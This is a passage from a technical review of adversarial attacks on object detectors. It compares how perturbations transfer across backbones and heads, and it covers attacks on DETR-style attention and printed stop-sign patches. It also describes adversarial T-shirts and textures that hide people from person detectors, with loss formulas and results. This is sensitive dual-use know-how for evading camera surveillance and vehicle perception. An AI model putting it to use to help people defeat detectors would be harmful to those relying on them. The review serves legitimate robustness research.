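| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
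| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

CAA and EBAD did much of their damage on the two surrogates, while OSFD transferred to every detector except DINO. With Faster R-CNN as the source, FCOS lost slightly more of its accuracy than Faster R-CNN itself. Mask R-CNN lost less than FCOS or DETR, even though it has the same two stages as the source. The difference in backbone evidently mattered more than the similarity in heads. However, attacks can transfer without a shared backbone, since OSFD computed on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of five detectors with other backbones by 84% to 93%.

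In this test, OSFD computed on YOLOv3 changed images more visibly than EBAD at ε = 10, according to LPIPS, which measures visible difference using a neural network's features. OSFD scored 0.19 and EBAD 0.11, although OSFD's largest pixel change was smaller, at about 7 levels. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

Winter and colleagues also report separate scores for localisation and classification. The scores for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. When OSFD was computed on Faster R-CNN itself, the detector still located and correctly labelled about 24% of the true objects, but its mAP fell to about 3%. False boxes must have scored higher than many of the correct ones.

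### Does transfer depend more on the backbone or the head?

Li and colleagues tested this in their study of backbones and robustness. They combined three types of detector (Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a relative of DETR) with two backbones, ResNet-50 and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. They then computed perturbations on each of the six detectors, with ε = 4, and applied them to the other five.

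Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone had a clean AP50 of 55.4% on COCO. A perturbation computed on the detector itself lowered this to 32.4%. A perturbation from FCOS with the same backbone lowered it to 36.3%, while one from Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered it only to 41.0%. The advantage of sharing a backbone rather than a detector design was smaller for DN-DETR with ResNet-50. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN and FCOS with ResNet-50 lowered its AP50 to about 34%, and one from DN-DETR with ConvNeXt-T lowered it to 35.3%.

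Li and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer more easily between detectors with different heads than between detectors with different backbones. They note that DN-DETR's backbone has about 23 million parameters and the rest of the detector about 20 million, so size alone does not explain the backbone's influence. But all six detectors were adversarially trained, and their backbones were adversarially pre-trained. Detectors with the same backbone also seem to have started from the same backbone weights, which were then trained at only a tenth of the usual learning rate. The results may therefore reflect shared weights more than shared architecture.

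Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found the opposite pattern. PGD perturbations computed on a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced that model's COCO-style AP by 32.5 points. They measured transfer as the target's AP loss divided by the source's. This ratio was 106% for a DETR with ResNet-101 and 55% for a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. In this test, the perturbations transferred better between detectors that shared a head than between detectors that shared a backbone.

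Differences in the backbones and attacks can reconcile the two results. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are closely related, whereas ConvNeXt is a different design. Nazeri and colleagues also attacked DETR's class predictions with plain PGD, without the momentum and transformations that made TOG transfer well in the OSFD experiments. The head's influence probably depends on the attack and is smallest for attacks such as OSFD that use no outputs.

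Nazeri and colleagues also report that the one-step FGSM transfers better to Faster R-CNN than PGD does, with a ratio of 67%. The higher ratio is misleading for an attacker because FGSM did much less damage to the source model. PGD lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by about 18 points, compared with about 8 for FGSM.

### Why DINO lost so little

The benchmark's version of DINO, a detector in the DETR family, has a large transformer backbone, Swin-L. Winter and colleagues describe a gap in transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. They also point out that DINO never served as a surrogate. DINO's size is another possible explanation.

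DINO is not robust to attacks computed on DINO itself. Yahn and colleagues developed AFOG, which raises the box and class losses with PGD while learning how strongly to perturb each pixel:

x′ = Π(x + A ⊙ P)

P is the perturbation, A is a map of weights that starts at 1 everywhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. At each step, the attack updates P and A and clips the result to the budget. The map A, called attention, is part of the attack, not the detector, so AFOG also works on convolutional detectors. AFOG lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 67.4% to 2.4%, about as far as TOG did.

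A detector's size offers little protection against a white-box attack. With ε = 8 and ten steps, AFOG reduced the COCO-style mAP of DINO with Swin-L from 56.8% to 7.3%, and a variant that makes objects vanish reduced it to 2.4%. The largest of the twelve transformer detectors in the study, which has an EVA backbone and more than a billion parameters, fell from 62.1% to 12.2% under the main attack and to 4.1% under the vanishing variant.

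AFOG's perturbations are fragile, however. When Winter and colleagues computed them on DETR with a maximum change of 30 levels, mAP fell to 13.2%, but resizing the perturbed images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.6%. They therefore left AFOG out of their main comparison.

A newer attack targets the attention inside the detector. In a DETR-style encoder, each position of the feature map gathers information from other positions, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used PGD to push the scores behind these weights towards a useless pattern, such as equal weight everywhere. They did this only for positions inside detected objects, and the loss contains no box or class terms.

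With the same budget and number of steps as AFOG, this attack lowered the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.1% to 1.0%. The version that worked best against DINO with Swin-L reverses the order of the scores, and it lowered mAP from 56.8% to 1.4%. Random noise of the same size left the two detectors at 39.9% and 56.2%. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) also attacks attention, but with a visible patch.

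Jayasundara and colleagues found that all four patterns they tried worked, and concluded that the weakness lies in the attention itself. This does not follow, because the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder. It therefore also changes the features that the attention combines, and those changes may cause part of the damage.

Their transfer tests are more useful for explaining the benchmark. When both detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, a perturbation computed on DETR lowered DINO's mAP from 49.2% to 12.2%, a relative loss of about 75%. AFOG's perturbation lowered it to 17.8%. DINO's own design therefore doesn't stop perturbations from transferring, at least from another detection transformer with the same type of backbone.

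The benchmark is also evidence against the idea that transformers in general explain DINO's smaller loss. DETR lost 93% of its mAP to OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN, and Mask R-CNN with the much smaller Swin-T backbone lost 78%. DINO wasn't one of the surrogates, but that can't explain much by itself, because FCOS, DETR and YOLOX weren't surrogates either and lost between 70% and 97% to the same perturbation.

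The surrogate's similarity to the target seems to matter. DINO's loss rose from 15% to 40% when the OSFD perturbation was computed on Mask R-CNN instead of Faster R-CNN. Mask R-CNN's Swin-T backbone is a smaller version of DINO's Swin-L. DINO's remaining resistance could come from the size of Swin-L, its training, or the lack of a closer surrogate. Testing OSFD on DINO with several sizes of Swin backbone would help separate these explanations, as would computing the perturbation on another detector with Swin-L. The benchmark includes neither test.

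## Adversarial patches and physical objects

The perturbations described so far are added directly to the image file. An attacker who can only change an object in front of the camera has much less control. The camera may film the object from any distance, at any angle and in any light, and printers reproduce some colours badly. But this attacker needs no access to the camera's output and can make large, visible changes that would exceed a budget like ε = 8.

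Distance alone removes much of a pattern. If a 30-inch stop sign is 60 pixels wide in the image, each pixel covers half an inch of the sign. At four times the distance, each pixel covers two inches, and finer details blend into an average colour. The sign also moves across the image as the camera approaches, so different anchors and proposals cover it from frame to frame.

### Optimising over random transformations

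The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. The attacker looks for a single pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise E_{t∼T} [log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original object, x′ the altered one and y′ the class the attacker wants. The transformation t is drawn at random from a set T that includes rotations, rescalings and lighting changes. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the altered object's colours close to the original's, and d measures the colour difference after the transformation, as the camera would record it. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations and follows the average gradient.

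Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's stop-sign score to 0.05 at 10 feet but leaves it at 0.90 at 20 and 30 feet, for an average of 0.62. Another lowers the score to 0.30 at all three distances. An attacker who optimised for 10 feet alone would choose the first pattern, but one who minimised the average score would choose the second, which keeps the score below a threshold of 0.5 at each distance.

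Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. They also simulated camera noise and colour errors in the printing. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier chose "rifle" 82 times and a kind of turtle twice. They also made a baseball that the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59% of photographs. They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which helps explain why physical attacks on detectors are so conspicuous.

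### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks posed little threat to detectors. When they filmed altered stop signs outdoors, the alterations barely affected detection. Evtimov and colleagues then used printed posters and stickers to make two road-sign classifiers misread real stop signs.

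Lu's group ran Faster R-CNN and YOLO on the photographs and videos of those signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that both detectors found the sign in every photograph and detected the altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. Faster R-CNN was more accurate than YOLO, especially on small signs.

Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why signs made to fool classifiers might fail on detectors. The classifiers had received images cropped closely to the sign and resized to 32 × 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern reaches the classification step shifted by varying amounts. Lu's group had also tried and failed to build a sign that fooled a detector, but they said that detectors may not be immune.

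Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly. They took frames from 12 videos shot by a camera approaching stop signs and marked the sign's corners by hand. They then computed the gradient of the stop-sign score in each frame, mapped the gradients back onto a flat image of the sign and averaged them. This resembles expectation over transformation, but uses recorded views instead of random ones.

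They made three patterns. When they inserted these digitally into videos, Faster R-CNN detected the signs in 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. The first two patterns had no clear effect when printed. The detector found signs with these patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for ordinary signs nearby. Only the third and most extreme pattern worked in print. The table adds up the third pattern's results over two brightness levels and two backgrounds.

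| Distance | Ordinary sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 48 of 85 frames (56%) | 14 of 89 (16%) | 27 of 89 (30%) |
| Medium | 40 of 51 (78%) | 8 of 51 (16%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| Near | 63 of 69 (91%) | 56 of 69 (81%) | 44 of 69 (64%) |

The altered sign was hard to detect from a distance, but Faster R-CNN usually found it once the camera was near. The comparison with an ordinary sign probably understates the attack's effect at a distance, because the ordinary sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30, which made the ordinary sign harder to detect from far away. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign rarely worked, even in digital images. Lu and colleagues concluded that the box-prediction step acts as a natural defence.

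**ShapeShifter.** This attack, published in April 2018, produced much stronger results on Faster R-CNN. It combines expectation over transformation with a loss on every proposal:

minimise E [(1/m) Σᵢ L(rᵢ, y′)] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

The sum runs over the m proposals rᵢ that the RPN passes on, L is the head's classification loss for the wrong class y′, and c limits the change to the sign. At each step, the attacker runs the RPN on the current image and treats the resulting proposals as constants when computing the gradient. The attack changes only the red part of the sign so that people can still read the white lettering.

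The researchers photographed each printed sign indoors at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. With a sign designed to be labelled "person", Faster R-CNN's most confident label was "person" in 87% of the photographs and something other than "stop sign" in 93%. A sign designed to be labelled "sports ball" got that label in only 40%, though it also avoided "stop sign" in 93%. A third sign, designed only to avoid the label "stop sign", did so in 73%. All three failed at the steepest angle, 60 degrees, because the optimisation had not simulated slanted views. Less conspicuous versions did much worse, with success rates of 13% to 53% even when any wrong answer counted as a success.

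The researchers then drove towards each sign in a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with an ordinary stop sign beside it. Over 1,217 video frames, Faster R-CNN recognised the ordinary sign every time but labelled an altered sign as a stop sign only once. It usually detected nothing where the altered signs stood. The "person" sign got its intended label in 47% of frames and the "sports ball" sign in 36%. The test covered only slow drives past one printed copy of each sign, but its results contradict the idea that box prediction protects the detector.

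However, the signs transferred poorly. The table shows how many of the 15 indoor photographs each detector reported a stop sign in, so a low number means a successful attack.

| Detector | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign | Sign with no chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (source) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
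| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

Three of the four other Faster R-CNN models recognised nearly all the signs. Sharing a type of backbone did not ensure transfer either, since SSD with Inception-v2 resisted the attack better than SSD with MobileNet. *ShapeShifter* attacks only the head's class scores, and the digital attacks that used only a detector's outputs, with no technique to improve transfer, also tended to work on only one set of weights.

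**Signs made for YOLO.** Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, worked in the other direction. They optimised a full poster and a pair of stickers against YOLOv2 by lowering the highest stop-sign probability in any of its boxes, while randomly moving and rotating the sign. One extra loss term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Another, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

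TV(δ) = Σ |δ_{i+1,j} − δ_{i,j}| + |δ_{i,j+1} − δ_{i,j}|

Keeping this sum small produces broad patches of colour, which remain visible from farther away. The researchers then moved a camera towards the signs from 30 feet away and ran both detectors on the videos. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Attack and setting | YOLOv2 (source) | Faster R-CNN |
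|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5 | 40.2 |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0 | 58.9 |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5 | 18.9 |

The attack worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on its original target in one setting but transferred poorly in another. The test may overstate the attack's strength for two reasons. The Faster R-CNN model discarded detections below 80% confidence, so a sign detected at 70% counted as missed, whereas the ShapeShifter tests used a threshold of 30%. Eykholt and colleagues also give no miss rate for an ordinary sign under the same conditions.

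Together, these studies settled whether a printed sign can fool Faster R-CNN, but not whether an attacker would have reason to use one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. This is a good objection to the stop sign as a security scenario, but it applies less to attackers who want to hide themselves, because a person in an unusual shirt attracts less attention than a person covered by a sheet.

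### Universal Physical Camouflage

A stop sign is flat and rigid, while clothes stretch and fold. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* describes an attack, UPC, that computes patterns for a whole category of objects, such as people, and targets both stages of Faster R-CNN. Its loss for the RPN is

L_rpn = mean over proposals of [ℓ(sᵢ, background) + sᵢ · ‖dᵢ − Δdᵢ‖₁]

The first term in UPC's loss penalises any difference between the objectness score sᵢ and the score for background. The second pulls the box coordinates dᵢ towards a distorted box Δdᵢ. This second term is multiplied by sᵢ, so it shrinks as the objectness score falls, and the attack concentrates on boxes the RPN still scores highly. The shape loss in R-AP, the digital RPN attack, was instead far larger than the objectness loss.

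The full objective adds the head's two tasks:

L = L_rpn + λ₁ L_cls + λ₂ L_reg + L_tv

L_cls attacks the head's class scores, L_reg attacks its boxes, and L_tv smooths the pattern. For up to the first 100 iterations, λ₁ and λ₂ are zero, so the pattern is optimized only to reduce the number of good proposals. The attack then targets both stages until 95% of the training images fool the detector or it reaches 2,000 iterations. Throughout, every pixel stays within a fixed distance of its value in a natural picture, so that the result could pass for a printed design.

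Each iteration applies one set of random transformations to the whole image, to simulate changes in light and viewpoint, and another to the pattern alone, to simulate stretching cloth. The researchers measured the effect of each part on computer-generated people wearing eight patterned pieces. With the VGG-16 backbone, Faster R-CNN detected 98% of standing figures without patterns and 7% with the full attack. Detection rose to 66% without the cloth transformations but only to 18% without the RPN and box losses, so simulating the cloth mattered much more than attacking the first stage.

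For the physical tests, volunteers wore the patterns and held six poses in five indoor and outdoor settings. Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 still detected them in 17% to 35% of photographs, depending on the pose, and the ResNet-101 version detected them about as often. Ordinary pictures in the same places on the clothes had almost no effect. Reducing the number of patterned pieces from eight to three weakened the attack, and the VGG-16 version then detected the wearer in 67% to 83% of photographs.

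In videos of people walking towards the camera and changing pose, the detector found them in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. The attack worked better in bright light and worse at long distances, at wide angles and when motion blurred the pattern. The researchers also covered two cars with patterns, leaving the windows, lights and tyres clear. Faster R-CNN recognised the cars in 24% of photographs and 26% of video frames, all taken from 8 to 12 metres away.

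They tested transfer to other detectors on computer-generated walking figures. With a pattern made for the VGG-16 model, Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 detected 78% of the figures, YOLOv3 69% and RetinaNet 72%. SSD with VGG-16 detected 13%, down from 75% without the pattern. The shared backbone may explain part of that drop, but a pattern made for ResNet-101 reduced the same SSD to 16%, so this SSD may just be easy to fool.

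### How a patch affects objects it does not touch

A patch can also interfere with the detection of an object elsewhere in the picture. With VGG-16, each RPN output depends on a square 228 pixels wide, so a patch can change an anchor's score and box only if part of the patch lies within 114 pixels of the anchor's centre, both horizontally and vertically. With ZF, the square is 171 pixels wide and the limit is about 86 pixels.

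Distance also limits a patch's effect on the RoI head. The RPN's 228-pixel receptive field includes 32 pixels added by its 3 × 3 window (two steps of 16 pixels), so a single VGG-16 feature depends on a square 196 pixels wide. A patch more than about 100 pixels outside a proposal can't change the features that the head pools from it. Deeper backbones such as ResNet-101 have larger receptive fields, so a patch can affect both the RPN and the RoI head from farther away.

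A patch beyond this range can still generate proposals around itself. In the middle of an image, a 40-pixel patch overlaps the receptive fields of about (268/16)² ≈ 280 positions, or about 2,500 anchors. If enough of these anchors produce high-scoring boxes that survive NMS, those boxes could push the ones on a distant pedestrian out of the top 300 proposals.

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the ground truth of every training image with a single box around the patch, then adjusted the patch to lower the detector's training loss. A 20 × 20 patch with the target label "tv", placed in the corner of PASCAL VOC images, reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 from 75.1% to 1.0%. An untargeted patch reduced it to 2.9%. The detector's proposals, which spread over the image without the patch, clustered around it. The patch's position made little difference. With a patch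 labelled "bike", mAP was about 25% whether its location was fixed or random.

DPatch also seemed to transfer almost perfectly. A patch made for YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 1.7%, which is below the score with the untargeted patch made for Faster R-CNN itself, and a patch made for Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's score from 65.7% to 0.02%. However, Lee and Kolter (2019) found in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the method never limits the patch's pixels to valid colours. A patch with invalid colours can't be stored in a real image file or printed, and its extreme values may disrupt any network that receives them, which would explain the unusually good transfer.

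Lee and Kolter tested patches on YOLOv3, which had a clean AP50 of 55.4%. The original DPatch method lowered it to 9.2%, but only to 39.6% when they limited the patch to valid colours. The second test also moved, rotated and rescaled the patch, so the colour limit may not account for the whole difference. They attribute the weakness to DPatch's objective, which can largely be met when the detector finds the patch but still finds everything else. Their own attack instead raises the loss on the true objects, and it reduced AP50 to 13.8% with valid colours and random placement. A version printed on ordinary paper suppressed detections in live webcam video but had less effect on objects farther from the patch.

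A fall in mAP can also come from false detections on the patch itself. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) ignored these detections and tested only images in which the patch overlapped no object of the target class. A 100 × 100 patch in the corner of a 416 × 416 image lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.0% to 55.4%. Plain white and random-noise patches of the same size had no effect. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) likewise uses a white patch as the baseline, to separate the effect of the attack from that of covering part of the scene.

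They also trained a YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters in its later layers, which shrinks the receptive field. This version scored 59.6% both with and without an adversarial patch, which is strong evidence that the patch acts through the receptive field. However, the restriction lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Some certified defences against patches also limit the receptive field.

Saha and colleagues expect Faster R-CNN to have this weakness because it also computes features once for the whole image, but they did not test it. The background patches of Li, Bian and colleagues are better evidence than DPatch because they lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy without touching any object. Those patches were digital, though, and Lee and Kolter demonstrated their printed patch on YOLOv3 rather than Faster R-CNN.

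### Clothing that hides people

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) tested printed clothing against both types of detector. Its method adds a model of moving cloth to the random transformations. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), the researchers printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt to learn how the fabric deforms on a moving person. From the displaced points, they computed a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that moves each point to its new position and bends the area between them. They applied such warps during the optimisation so that the pattern would still work when the fabric folds or stretches.

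| Detector | Success in digital images (%) | Success on the printed shirt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74 | 57 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61 | 47 |

The results for the printed shirt are averages over video frames from indoor, outdoor and previously unseen settings. The attack's success rate was about 23% lower in relative terms with the printed shirt than in the digital attack on both detectors, so printing weakened the attack no more on the two-stage detector than on the other. An earlier patch that did not account for the movement of cloth had a success rate of about 25% at best on either detector.

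The 2023 survey also describes a patch from Facebook that targets YOLO, a one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN. It lowers the "person" score in YOLO and the objectness score in Faster R-CNN. Objectness may not be the best score to lower in Faster R-CNN, since Na and colleagues later hid groceries from it more effectively by lowering class scores.

A patch on the chest works only while it faces the camera. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) addresses this with a repeating pattern, any part of which should work as a patch. During optimisation, the method treats the pattern's opposite edges as joined and takes random crops, including some that cross a join. A tailor can then repeat the pattern over a whole garment, and the camera will record an effective section from any side. The researchers made clothes this way and used them against several person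 detectors.

Adversarial patches that work in simulation can fail outdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports a test in which a drone followed a Jeep carrying a printed patch and filmed other patches on the ground along its route. The researchers found no frame in which the patches worked as intended, even though the same approach had worked digitally.

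Success rates from different physical studies are also hard to compare because the cameras, angles and shadows differ. For this reason, *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests clothing against several defences, both digitally and with real garments, and reports that one outfit can defeat more than one of them. Clothes are a hard test for a defence that looks for a small suspicious rectangle, because the pattern covers much of the body. The paper also describes a newer way to design such clothes, which renders a camouflage texture on a 3D model of the garment and bends it with thin plate splines.

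## Are two-stage detectors more robust than one-stage detectors?

Published tests show no consistent advantage for either type. A strong white-box attack reduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained detectors of both types to almost zero. In other tests, Faster R-CNN is slightly more robust than one-stage detectors in some and slightly less robust in others, and the differences are usually small when the detectors share a backbone.

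### Reasons to expect a difference

The RoI head in Faster R-CNN evaluates each proposed region again and can label a false proposal as background or correct the box of a displaced one. The proposals also change with the image, so a perturbation computed on one set may fail on another.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason, citing an experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to fool with a patch attack called DPAttack. Each feature in Faster R-CNN, they suggest, depends on a smaller area of the image than in a one-stage detector such as YOLOv4, so a patch affects fewer features. This helps only against patches, because a whole-image perturbation changes the pixels behind every feature.

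On the other hand, Faster R-CNN reports a real object only if both stages work. Suppose a perturbation leaves a usable proposal on 60% of objects, and the head could still recognise 60% of all objects if given usable proposals. If the failures are independent, the detector finds 36% of the objects. If they always affect the same objects, it finds 60%. The second stage doesn't recover objects the first stage lost in either case. The attacker also has four training losses to raise, and a single change to the backbone's features can raise all of them.

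Having two stages gives little protection against false objects, even though both have to accept a box. The RPN passes its top 300 boxes to the head for every image, and many of them contain only background, so the attacker only has to make the head mislabel some of these.

Ma, Li and colleagues found in *Dangerous Cloak* (2022) that poisoned training images alone could plant a backdoor in YOLO models, but a backdoor in Faster R-CNN also required changes to the training procedure. This result concerns attackers who tamper with training and doesn't show how a trained detector responds to a perturbed image.

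### White-box attacks on ordinarily trained detectors

Li and colleagues ran three PGD attacks on each detector. The first raises the classification loss, the second raises the box loss, and the third raises both, weighting each object according to how many objects of its class are in the image. The scores are AP50 in percent.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
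|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | VOC, ε = 8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, ε = 8 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, ε = 4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | COCO, ε = 4 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | COCO, ε = 4 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Faster R-CNN had the lowest score under every attack on both datasets. The three COCO detectors all have a ResNet-50 backbone, so the type of backbone cannot explain their ranking. These results count against the idea that a second stage protects the detector. The clearest case is the box attack, which left DN-DETR with about a tenth of its clean accuracy and Faster R-CNN with almost none, although the RoI head exists partly to correct boxes.

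These differences matter little in practice, however, because a detector with an AP50 of 1.4% is as useless as one with 0.1%. When an attack defeats every model, the scores also don't show which would have failed first. Running the same attacks at a series of smaller budgets would be a better test.

### The same heads after adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the detectors with enough accuracy under attack to compare them meaningfully. Li and colleagues adversarially trained the three COCO detectors with two types of backbone and attacked them at ε = 4. The last column gives the lowest score under any of the three attacks, since a white-box attacker can choose the most effective one.

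| Backbone | Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Combined attack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50 | FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| ResNet-50 | DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Faster R-CNN | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 32.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | FCOS | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
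| ConvNeXt-T | DN-DETR | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

The detectors' robustness ranking depends on the attack. With ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN ranks as the most robust of the three under the combined attack, more than five points ahead of FCOS, but the least robust under the box attack, almost four points behind FCOS.

One reason is that the combined attack suits some detectors better than others. On Faster R-CNN, adding the box loss made the attack weaker than raising the classification loss alone, probably because it used part of the limited budget to move boxes that still counted as correct. On FCOS and DN-DETR, the combined attack was slightly stronger. The three detectors also define their boxes differently. Faster R-CNN predicts offsets from an anchor or proposal, while FCOS predicts distances to the four sides, so raising the box loss targets different quantities in the two detectors.

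In the last column, the heads differ by at most 3.4 points with ResNet-50, where DN-DETR scores highest, and by at most 2.0 with ConvNeXt-T, where Faster R-CNN does. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T has a larger effect, raising the lowest score by 3.5 to 6.9 points depending on the detector. Li and colleagues conclude that the head may not be critical to robustness when the backbone has been adversarially pre-trained. Their figures support this, although ConvNeXt-T also improved accuracy on clean images by about 3 to 7 points.

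The detectors do differ under the box attack, which harms Faster R-CNN the most. The difference is easier to see in the COCO-style AP because it also rewards tight boxes. With ResNet-50, the attack lowered this score from 29.9% to 19.7% for Faster R-CNN, but only from 30.5% to 27.1% for FCOS and from 31.8% to 25.0% for DN-DETR. Faster R-CNN is therefore an easier target for an attacker who wants to displace boxes. An attacker who only wants to reduce accuracy would use one of the other attacks, and the lowest scores are then nearly equal, at 14.8% for Faster R-CNN, 14.7% for FCOS and 15.9% for DN-DETR. With ConvNeXt-T, the lowest scores are between 18.7% and 19.0%.

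The detectors also fail in similar ways. Under the classification attack, all three mainly missed objects or reported objects where there was only background. The ResNet-50 versions scored only 5–6% AP on small objects. On large objects, DN-DETR had the highest AP before and after the attack, and each detector kept 54% or 55% of its clean AP.

### TOG on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3

TOG has an untargeted version, which raises all the training losses at once, and separate versions for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. The mislabelling version targets either the second most likely class or the least likely one.

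Chow and colleagues used these attacks in 2020 to compare Faster R-CNN with SSD and YOLOv3. These detectors differed in accuracy as well as in the number of stages. The Faster R-CNN was the least accurate on clean images, about 9 points behind the smaller SSD and 16 behind the larger YOLOv3.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG to run on detectors from MMDetection, a code library with pretrained models. They limited the attack to a change of 10 brightness levels and ten steps, and tested it on 5,000 COCO images. The clean scores show that their "mAP" here is AP50.

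| | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.1 | 52.8 |
| Untargeted, 1 step | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| Vanishing, 1 step | 44.8 | 39.9 |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| Vanishing, 10 steps | 40.2 | 32.1 |
| Seconds per image, untargeted, 10 steps | 3.9 | 0.9 |

After ten untargeted steps, Faster R-CNN lost 56% of its clean score and YOLOv3 lost 59%. The gap was wider for the vanishing attack, with losses of 31% and 39%. The attack also took more than four times as long on Faster R-CNN, which could matter to an attacker perturbing live video.

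This small advantage for the two-stage detector disappears under a stronger attack. Li and colleagues also attacked a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 on COCO, using less than half the budget but twice as many steps, and reduced its score to 0.1%. The 25.8% score therefore reflects what one implementation of TOG achieves in ten steps, and is far above what the detector would score against a determined attacker.

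### Targeted and untargeted attacks in DetectSec

Du, Ji and colleagues (2022) built *DetectSec*, a common platform for such comparisons, with 13 attacks, 13 defences and 18 detectors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, 12 of the detectors have two stages and six have one. They add that only two of the attacks were designed for object detection, while the other 11 came from image classification.

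Du and colleagues report that targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones on two-stage detectors. This is surprising because an untargeted attack on a classifier is easier. It succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, so every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

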